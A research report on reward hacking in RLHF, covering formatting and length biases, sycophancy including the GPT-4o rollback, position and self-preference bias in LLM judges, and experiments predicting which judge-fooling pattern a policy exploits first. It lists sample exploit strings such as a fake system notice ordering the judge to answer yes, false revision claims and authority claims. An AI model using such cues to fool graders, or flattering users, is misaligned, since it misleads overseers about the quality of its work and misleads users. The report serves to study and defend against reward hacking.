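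One of their tests used best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change. With the chat model Llama-3-8B-it and up to 256 responses per prompt, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

They started training from Llama-3-8B-SFT, which used much less formatting. They trained it with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses that a reward model has ranked. One DPO run used all the prompts in a single pass, and another split them into three rounds, with fresh responses and a new reference policy for each round.

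| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO, single pass | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

After the single pass, lists had gained 18 percentage points and bold text fewer than 4. After three rounds, both had gained between 26 and 29 points. This order fits the exact formula for all-or-nothing features, in which a common feature gains first and a rare one with a larger bonus catches up as optimisation continues.

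The same numbers also suggest that the two biases were never equal. In each of the three runs, the log-odds of bold text rose three to five times as much as those of lists. If the two features were independent, the bonus for bold text would be three to five times as large. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a feature, not by how much, so win rates of 83% and 80% can occur even when w differs greatly. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that the bold bias tended to dominate when they injected the two in equal proportions.

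Their explanation for the drift is that a policy can usually change its formatting more easily than it can improve its answers. In terms of the covariance rule, a model's attempts at one prompt vary more in layout than in quality. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much quality varied, and the policies may have improved too. Three rounds of DPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 10.2% to 33.06%, but the judge on that benchmark is GPT-4, which has the same bias toward bold text and lists. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with three-round DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO.

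The control reward model, trained without any added pairs, favoured bold text in 57.5% of test pairs but lists in only 51%, which is close to no bias. Policies selected or trained with it still came to use more lists. The audit pairs differed only in the list, whereas answers that a model chooses to write as lists probably differ in other ways, such as being longer or covering more points. Lists evidently covaried with reward across the policies' answers, even though the slope for lists was near zero.

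### Flattery

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is another all-or-nothing feature, with a squared spread of p(1−p). Shapira and colleagues find that, under a heavy KL penalty, the share of agreeing responses changes by about

p(1−p) · (average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting ones) / β

A policy that almost always corrects the user, or almost always agrees, barely changes even if the gap in scores is large.

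To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 responses, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to be accurate. They scored these with three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each reward model, the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

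They then checked whether the sign of this gap predicted the effect of optimisation. When they used best-of-n sampling with a different policy, the rate of agreement rose with n on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. A public model trained with PPO from the same starting point also agreed with users more often than the starting policy did.

The best-of-n result is good evidence for the direction of the shift, but not for its size. Forcing half of the responses to agree sets p at 0.5 for every prompt, so the result reflects the judge's side of the formula but not how often the policy would have agreed unprompted. The two halves also came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to a warmer or more assertive style.

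They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing, which is to subtract the effective bonus described earlier from the score of every agreeing response. They didn't test this correction in training, and it depends on a detector of agreement that stays accurate while a policy is optimising against it.

### Length, and what replaces it

Length is among the best-documented cases of reward hacking. As Lamparth and colleagues recount, by 2024 Singhal and colleagues and, separately, Park and colleagues had shown that learned rewards correlate with length and that policies trained on them become wordy. In early responses, benchmark designers estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its rival's, while others subtracted a length penalty from the reward or trained a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. Some developers have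 since curated their training data so heavily that the bias has reversed. In work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, newer reward models sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a maths problem over a long correct one.

Lamparth and colleagues looked at what else changes when a developer penalises length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, using GRPO for 600 steps with groups of four responses, a β of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per response. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score and trained four runs at each of three values of λ. They measured confidence by asking the policy factual questions from TriviaQA and having it state the probability that its answer was right.

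| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice scores did not fall. But at λ = 8 the policy was more confident and much less accurate on open questions, and its confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. These problems did not appear without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction for one bias moves the optimisation pressure to another.

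Under the covariance rule, a penalty on length can make a policy sound more confident through correlation, though this depends on how the developer limits the policy's movement. Hedges and caveats take up tokens, so shorter answers probably tend to sound more certain. If length and confidence have a negative covariance under the starting policy, penalizing length raises confidence even when confidence has no effect on the judge's score. Lamparth and colleagues add that reward models tend to score confidence as a sign of quality, which would also raise it.

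The second route is a fixed KL budget. Suppose the judge with the three biases trains a policy under a cap of 2 nats. Length uses nearly all of it, 53% of responses end with a summary, and the odd phrase appears in about one response in 8,000. If the length bias is removed completely, β has to drop from 0.103 to 0.042 for the policy to use the same 2 nats, so summaries rise to 82% and the phrase to one response in eight. The judge's bonuses for these two features haven't changed, but the KL that had gone to length now goes to them.

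With a fixed β and independent features, removing the length bias would not change the other two features. GRPO falls in between because it divides each score by the group's standard deviation. In this example, removing the length bias cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 0.205 to 0.046, so the advantage from a summary becomes about 4.5 times as large.

The experiment doesn't show which route the policy took, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence had more influence on the policy after the penalty. The size of the penalty suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and at λ = 8 they ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. A penalty that strong probably replaced the bias toward length with one toward brevity, which would discourage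 anything that makes a response longer.

Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew by 0.19 from λ = 0 to λ = 8, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15. Confidence rose by 0.04. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes at λ = 4 were at or near the edge of statistical significance. All twelve runs used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

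Miao and co-workers, whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, also used PPO to train policies with a length penalty. They found that the remaining reward hacking was over-cautious refusal. This is almost the opposite of overconfidence, which suggests that the bias that replaces length depends on the reward model and the starting policy. But they identified the refusals from examples and did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

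Penalising length should also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Yet in the GRPO runs, the rate at which the policy abandoned a correct answer when challenged did not change significantly. That rate was already 65% before training, and giving in to a challenge is a different behaviour from siding with someone in a personal dispute.

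### A correction that passed its audit

Lamparth and colleagues also tested corrections published by other researchers, this time with best-of-n sampling. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and one of five reward models picked the one it scored highest. The first correction, by Huang and co-workers, fits a curve of score against length over a large set of responses and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

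That correlation pools responses to different prompts, but selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction often made the length bias worse. For the smallest Skywork model, it changed the correlation between score and length from +0.088 to −0.228. On GSM8K, it strengthened the four newer reward models' preference for length. For two of the five reward models, the responses chosen after the correction lost slightly more often than they won against those chosen before it (win rates of 48.7% and 48.2%). Two others gained slightly. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

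A second correction, by Fein and co-workers, uses long and short responses to the same prompt to estimate the direction for length inside the reward model, then removes that direction. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval. It also improved the chosen responses for four of them, but for the fifth the win rate fell to 46.2%. Most of these effects are small, but the comparison supports measuring spread and slope within prompts.

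Lamparth and colleagues prove that no audit on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a good correction from a harmful one. In their example, responses have three features that are independent in the audit set. The judge's score is the sum of all three, but only the third is real quality. A developer corrects the score by removing the first. Under the best policy, this changes average quality by −c/β, where c is the covariance between the first and third features under the starting policy. If c is −0.5, quality rises by 0.5/β, and if c is +0.5, it falls by the same amount. The audit scores are the same in both cases because only the starting policy differs.

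The proof holds only if the audit set differs from the starting policy's own output. Auditors who sample from the starting policy and know β can use the weighting method described earlier, but that method still misses rare exploits.

Audits do have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models by Wen and co-workers, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation with output quality of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO. But such scores rarely come with a check for side effects. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough about how other features changed to rule out substitution.

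### A case from a deployed product

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

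In the post-mortem passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said its changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The covariance rule shows how a modest change of this kind could reverse a policy's direction. When the reward is a weighted sum of signals, a feature's covariance with the reward is the same weighted sum of the feature's covariances with each signal. Suppose flattery has a covariance of −0.02 with the main signal and +0.05 with user ratings. Flattery declines as long as ratings have less than about 29% of the total weight and grows once they have more, even though neither signal has changed. A chat model can easily vary how warmly it agrees with someone, so its responses would differ enough in flattery for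 either signal to shift the policy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI launched the update because users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Those users were the same kind of people whose ratings had entered the reward, so the tests were likely to share the reward's bias.

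A small bias acting on an easily varied feature could explain this case, but a large bias could explain it equally well. In its account, OpenAI does not say how much more the ratings signal rewarded a flattering answer than a candid one, or how much the earlier model's answers to the same prompt varied in flattery. Telling the two explanations apart would require sampling responses from the model before the update, measuring the flattery in each, and scoring each with every reward signal.

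## Biases on things the policy does not control, such as answer order

The formulas for rare phrases and for length apply to features that some of the policy's responses already have. The program that assembles the judge's prompt sets the position in a pair, so the policy can't change it, however large the KL budget. The table sorts some common judge biases by what sets the feature during training.

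| Feature that affects the judge | Who sets it during training |
|---|---|
| Which of two answers comes first | The training pipeline |
| The names the judge's prompt gives the answers, such as "Assistant A" | The training pipeline |
| The order of the score options in the judge's instructions | The training pipeline |
| Length, layout, tone | The policy |
| A citation, a claim of popularity, a claim of careful revision | The policy (in an audit, the auditor) |
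| Resemblance to the judge's own writing | Both: developers pick the two models, the policy picks the words |

### What position bias does to a pairwise reward

Reward models that score one response at a time have no position bias between answers. In pairwise training, the policy's response is compared with another, and the reward depends on which one wins. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a writing model this way in *Writing-Zero*, comparing each response with one picked at random from the same group.

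Let Δ be the difference in quality between the policy's response and its rival, on a scale where an unbiased judge picks the policy's response with probability σ(Δ). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), not the spread. If the judge favours the first answer by c, the policy's response wins with probability σ(Δ + c) when it comes first and σ(Δ − c) when it comes second. With a random order, the expected win rate is

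W(Δ) = ½ σ(Δ + c) + ½ σ(Δ − c)

Both terms rise with Δ, so W rises with Δ for any value of c. The response that wins most often is therefore the one that would win most often with an unbiased judge.

Order bias does weaken the signal. With c = 2, the first of two equally good answers wins 88% of the time. The slope of W at Δ = 0 is σ(c)·(1 − σ(c)) = 0.105, which is 42% of the 0.25 for an unbiased judge. A response with Δ = 1 wins 61% of its comparisons instead of 73%. Under a KL penalty, the smaller slope has the same effect as multiplying β by 2.4 when differences in quality are small. The signal is weaker only for close comparisons, and above a Δ of about 1.7 the biased judge's slope is steeper than the unbiased judge's. But many comparisons are probably close when the rival comes from the same policy.

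GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so the weaker signal makes updates noisier relative to the signal rather than smaller. If the judge's verdicts are independent, detecting a small difference in quality at c = 2 takes about 5.7 times as many comparisons as with an unbiased judge. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging reduces this to 2.4 times as many. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training that does this, with each response in a group of n taking part in 2(n − 1) comparisons.

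A position bias can also change what the policy learns even if the policy doesn't exploit it. For example, the reward may be the pairwise judge's verdict plus a bonus from a rule, such as a format check. The bias then reduces the influence of quality to 42% of its unbiased level but doesn't change the format bonus, so format counts 2.4 times as much relative to quality as the developers intended.

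### Fixed order

Some pipelines might always put the policy's response first and a reference answer second. The win probability is then σ(Δ + c), which still rises with Δ. The position helps every response in a group equally, but it makes nearly all of them win. If eight responses are each as good as the reference, all eight win 36% of the time at c = 2, and then every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The problem gets worse as the policy improves. At Δ = 1, with the same c, the win rate is 95% and the slope is 23% of its unbiased value.

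Putting the policy's response second works better for a judge that favours the first answer, because the slope then grows until Δ reaches 2. In either order, the win rate misstates quality. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that the effects of quality and order can be separated using verdicts in both orders, but not in only one. In this report's notation, the log-odds of a win are Δ + c in one order and Δ − c in the other, so half their sum is Δ and half their difference is c.

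*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which studies image judges, warns that a judge sensitive to order produces a spurious reward tied to input order. This reward is only noise when the order is random, but it becomes an incentive if the order depends on what the policy wrote. If a pipeline lists answers as they finish generating, shorter answers tend to come first, and a judge with c = 2 would then pick the shorter of two equally good answers 88% of the time. The policy could easily exploit this, because length varies in almost every group.

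### How large position effects are

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice and asked three judges to compare the answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8% and favoured the first answer in 75%. Renaming the assistants in the prompt cut Claude-v1's preference for the first answer to 11.2%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The test was hard because the two answers were so similar that even people sometimes couldn't tell which was better.

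Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT judge its own answers to 80 questions against those of the open model Vicuna-13B. Vicuna-13B won on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second, even though the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. With GPT-4 as the judge, swapping the order changed the verdict on 46.3% of the same pairs, but on only 5% when Vicuna-13B was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B. A constant bias c would produce this pattern, because it can reverse a verdict only when the quality difference is small.

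Three more recent audits report widely varying figures. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counted inconsistent verdicts on 1,120 pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used 534 pairs from JudgeBench and 1,802 from MT-Bench, two standard test sets. Zhou and colleagues, as noted earlier, counted only correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | Audit | Verdicts that changed with the order |
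|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | 76.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shaik and colleagues, JudgeBench | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shaik and colleagues, MT-Bench | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhou and colleagues | 45.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Zhou and colleagues | 25.4% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | Zhou and colleagues | 9.6% |
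| DeepSeek-R1 | Zhou and colleagues | 7.9% |

The three flip rates for Qwen3-8B differ by a factor of more than two, so a flip rate depends on the set of pairs and the prompt as well as the judge. Answer order does cause the flips. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

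A c of 2 is a severe case. Jia and colleagues found that Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time on pairs presented in both orders. If the answers were equally good, that would mean a c of 0.4, which leaves the slope at 96% of its unbiased value. Their pairs differed in quality, so the true c was probably larger. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a judge that ranked five responses ranked the response in each position first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on the position, which is close to the 20% expected by chance.

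The bias's effect on accuracy is harder to measure. Shaik and colleagues report that verdicts were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdict flipped with answer order and 60% to 69% of the others. But one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair must be wrong, so accuracy on these pairs has to average 50% over both orders, and the pairs may also be harder. Wang, Li and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, using six judgments per question from each judge. Splitting the six between both orders instead of using one order raised agreement with human labels from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT and from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4. These gains amount to one to three questions out of 80.

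Answer order can have a much larger effect. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the reward model RRM-7B on PPE-IFEval, a set of instruction-following comparisons. The model was right 75.8% of the time in one order, 29.6% in the other, and 51% when the order was random. Its verdicts would be almost pure noise as a training reward on such tasks. The paper's own judge varied by less than two points across orders, but its developers still randomised the order when collecting rewards.

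Order can matter even for a judge that sees a single response. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared how judges ranked responses when the rubric's score options were in a fixed order and when the order was balanced. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure, the top-ranked response changed for 21% to 38% of prompts. GRPO subtracts any shift that is the same for every response, but a changed ranking means that the order of the options moved some responses' scores more than others. The order can therefore change which responses training reinforces.

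### When the policy sets the order

Whether a policy can exploit position bias therefore depends on the pipeline as well as the judge. Jia and colleagues trained their judge with GRPO, so in that stage the judge was the policy, and it output a pair of scores. If the better answer had always come first in its training data, it could have earned full reward by always favouring the first answer. They presented pairs in both orders and gave less weight to correct verdicts on whichever side the judge was favouring in that batch. The share of verdicts for the first answer settled near 50%.

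A policy also sets the order when it writes several candidates in one output. Suppose a prompt asks for two drafts and a recommendation, and the reward is 1 if the judge agrees with the recommendation. If the drafts are equally good and the policy always recommends the first, a judge with c = 2 agrees 88% of the time. If the policy starts out recommending each draft half the time, always recommending the first requires a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With five drafts it would take 1.6 nats, compared with 13.8 for the odd phrase in the earlier example. An agent that writes the script comparing its own work with a baseline could also choose the order.

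To audit judges, Zhou and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between two answers, which makes the later one look like a revision. This reversed 33.7% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct verdicts and 7.1% of Qwen3-8B's. A policy could open its own response with the same words and might benefit whenever that response came second, although a judge may treat the phrase differently when it is clearly part of one answer.

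### A judge's preference for its own style

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but the data were too limited to establish a bias. Later estimates vary widely. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38% to +90% across judges on a single dataset. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that GPT and Claude judges favour other models of their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges don't. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen 72B was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

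During training, a bonus for belonging to the judge's model family would cancel out, because every response in a group would get it. Responses can still differ in how closely they resemble the judge's writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that self-preference may be part of a broader preference for text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigns high probability.

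If so, the formula for the best policy shows what the bias rewards. Suppose the judge adds w to the score for each nat of a response's log-probability under its own model, p_J. Then, apart from the rest of the score,

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · p_J(y|x)^(w/β)

If the judge and the starting policy are the same model, the formula gives π0 raised to the power 1 + w/β, which is equivalent to sampling whole responses from the starting policy at a lower temperature. At w = β, two phrasings with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%, with a divergence of 0.02 nats. The policy would drift towards what it already writes most often and lose variety. If the judge comes from another family, the policy may rarely write the text to which the judge assigns the highest probability, so the same bonus would require more divergence. The formula is a simplification because perplexity averages over tokens,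 while the formula uses the total, which also favours short responses.

### Cues that auditors insert

Several biases seem outside the policy's control only because an auditor added the cue. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added cues to answers to 4,500 questions and had seven judges score the answers from 1 to 10. The cues included the prefix "GPT-4:", a scholarly citation, a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, and a statement that the answer had been carefully revised. A policy could write any of these itself.

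Only the claim of careful revision clearly raised scores. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, it added about 0.8 points on average across nine benchmarks, and more than 1 on two of them. The "GPT-4:" prefix and the citation made almost no difference, and the favourable reviewer note lowered scores by about 0.5. Training would therefore reward a policy for claiming to have revised its answer, but not for inventing a favourable reviewer note.

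The bonus for the revision claim is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the starting policy made the claim in, hypothetically, one response out of 10,000, the claim would appear in most responses at a β below about 0.009. The β of 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1 is well below that threshold.

The largest effects in this audit were penalties. A note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average, twice as much as the revision claim raised them. A policy that never writes such notes already avoids this penalty, so it has nothing to gain from the bias.

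## Predicting the first exploit from how often the policy produces it

At DeepSeek-R1's β, the claim of careful revision would become universal only if training reached the optimum, and a real run may not get close. If a policy makes the claim in one response out of 10,000 and each step has 256 responses, the claim appears about once every 39 steps, and the bonus has no effect in the steps between.

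### Rarity in nats and in samples

If one feature appears in 1% of the starting policy's responses and another in 0.1%, making the first universal takes 4.6 nats of KL divergence and making the second universal takes 6.9, or 50% more. At β = 0.1, the bonus needed to put the feature in most responses is 0.46 for the first and 0.69 for the second. But the average wait for a first appearance is ten times as long for the second, at 1,000 responses instead of 100. With 256 responses per step, the policy initially produces the first feature two or three times per step and the second about once every four steps.

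As noted earlier, the average wait is the exponential of the KL divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved more generally that estimating an average under a target distribution from another distribution's samples takes about exp(KL) samples, provided the log of the probability ratio varies little.

Developers limit nats through β or a KL cap, though, while the number of samples depends on the batch size and the length of the run. Weakening the KL penalty makes the one-in-a-million phrase from the earlier example worth adopting, but it doesn't make the policy more likely to write it for the first time.

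As in the toy model of training without a penalty, the slow part is the beginning, when the policy has to show the feature and the judge has to accept it in the same response. Lyu and colleagues define exposure as propensity times false-positive rate (FPR), which is the chance that both happen. The exposures below are multiplied by the 256 responses in each of their steps, so they give the expected number of rewarded responses per step at the start of training. If the judge accepts a feature 90% of the time, its exposure is 2.3 at a propensity of 1% and 0.23 at 0.1%.

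### Seeding the patterns

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy exploits first. They used 14 families of judge-fooling answers, 13 from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and one, openers such as "Thought process:", from Zhao and colleagues. One string represents each family. The strings include "{", "True", 1,000 random characters, and a fake system notice ordering the judge to answer yes. Two others are a claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct.") and an empty explanation ("Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems"). Automatic detectors assign a response to a family only if the pattern dominates it, so an answer with real mathematical work never counts.

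The audit tested seven judges on 471 problems, using the exact strings because a string's FPR could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its task was to solve maths problems with integer answers. It first attempted each of 21,845 problems eight times. Problems it solved once or twice went into a hard pool, and those it solved five to seven times went into an easy pool.

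Because the policy almost never wrote these patterns unprompted, Lyu and colleagues raised their frequency. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of the answers with the patterns. This approach has a precedent in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a test environment where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the code that checks the solution. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to tamper when put straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not learned to tamper on 15,599 solutions, about 1.2% of which contained tampering. In later reinforcement learning, two of these models tampered in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak, although one of similar size never did.

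Lyu and colleagues used doses of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0% per family and assigned them in a Latin square, a design in which every group receives every dose once:

| Group of families | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (five families) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| B (five families) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| C (four families) | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Each judge has the same FPRs under all three seeds, so the design varies propensity while holding the judge fixed. To measure propensity, Lyu and colleagues sampled each fine-tuned policy 16 times on 250 problems per pool. They recorded every exposure before training began.

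Each run then trained for 300 GRPO steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice each. For each pattern, the researchers measured the share of outputs that showed the pattern and were wrong but that the judge accepted. Onset was the first evaluation at which this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value, provided the next evaluation also met that threshold.

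The main experiment had 36 runs. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, both pools and three seeds. Nine used three held-out judges on the hard pool, and three were controls without seeding.

### Which pattern came first

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure.

| Score | Runs in which the top-scoring pattern came first (of 12) | AUROC, 24 core runs |
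|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues reversed the sign of accuracy, assuming that a less accurate judge is easier to exploit. The resulting AUROC of 0.379 means policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges, though with only four judges, this might not hold for others.

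Exposure's AUROC is only 0.037 higher than FPR's, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.055. Much of the ranking is easy because policies exploited only nine of the 336 combinations of run and pattern in the core runs, so any score that is low for the many patterns a judge never accepts will do well. Predicting which of the 14 patterns a policy exploits first is a harder test, and FPR alone was right half the time. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

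The twelve successes are also not fully independent, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. Nor do the results show that propensity and FPR deserve equal weight, because every winner would have ranked first with the logarithm of propensity weighted anywhere from 0.46 to 1.66 times as heavily as the logarithm of FPR.

Seeding had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than a developer would be likely to miss. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs that each seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted that one pattern would be exploited first, while either FPR or propensity alone predicted the other. They also recorded a predicted onset with a 90% window.

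| Judge and seed | Higher-exposure pattern | Other seeded pattern | Predicted onset (window) | Actual onset | Later onset of the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0 | Authority claim, 3.33 | Empty explanation, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1 | Authority claim, 3.37 | Empty explanation, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0 | "{", 4.33 | "Thought process:", 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
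| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 | "{", 4.55 | "Thought process:", 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0 | Empty explanation, 3.23 | Fake system notice, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1 | Empty explanation, 3.66 | Fake system notice, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

The higher-exposure pattern came first in all six runs, even though it had the lower FPR in the first four and the lower propensity in the last two. But Lyu and colleagues trained only on policies where the top exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's and the disagreement between the scores survived resampling of the audit data. They replaced a third pairing that failed the resampling check. The result is good evidence that both factors matter, but not that exposure can separate patterns with similar scores.

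No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. This threshold, set by the core runs, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with held-out judges, which tested whether the method transfers. Of the five held-out runs with exploitation, the highest-exposure pattern was exploited first in all five, and the highest-FPR pattern in three. Exposure had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.979 for FPR alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

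### How long the policy takes

Over the 12 first onsets, Lyu and colleagues fitted

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 · ln(exposure)

so doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halves the time to onset. For a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the fit predicts onset at about step 120 from a propensity of 1% and at about step 1,280 from 0.1%, more than four times the length of the run.

The toy model gives the same relationship. The time a rare feature takes to spread is inversely proportional to its bonus times its starting share, and so to its exposure if the bonus is proportional to the FPR. The number of rewards it receives while spreading depends only on the rise in its log-odds, so that number varies much less between patterns than the time does. In the real runs, patterns had between 234 and 804 rewarded responses by onset.

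The 12 winners also collected rewards 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as their starting exposure implied, as expected from a self-reinforcing process. For a pattern that starts at 3% with an FPR of 60%, the toy model gives a factor of about 1.8.

A rival account is based on KL divergence. If each step raised the pattern's log-odds by a fixed amount for a given judge, the time to onset would grow with ln(1/p) instead of 1/p. Lyu and colleagues computed a version of this, ln(1/p) divided by the gap between the pattern's FPR and the judge's average acceptance rate. Its rank correlation with onset was 0.73, and that of exposure was −0.84, since higher exposure goes with earlier onset. With 14 onsets in total, the difference in strength is suggestive at most.

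The fit also predicts onset too late for low-share runs. All six reached onset at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, and they fell inside their windows partly because each window extends almost a factor of two in either direction. In the coding runs in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to an earlier onset.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

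Exploitation occurred in 12 main runs, all on the hard pool. On the easy pool, policies did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4, well above the level at which they exploited patterns on the hard pool. The judges accepted the same share of pattern responses, 14.7%, in both pools.

The difference comes from what a reward is worth within its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

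√( 7(1−q) / (8q) )

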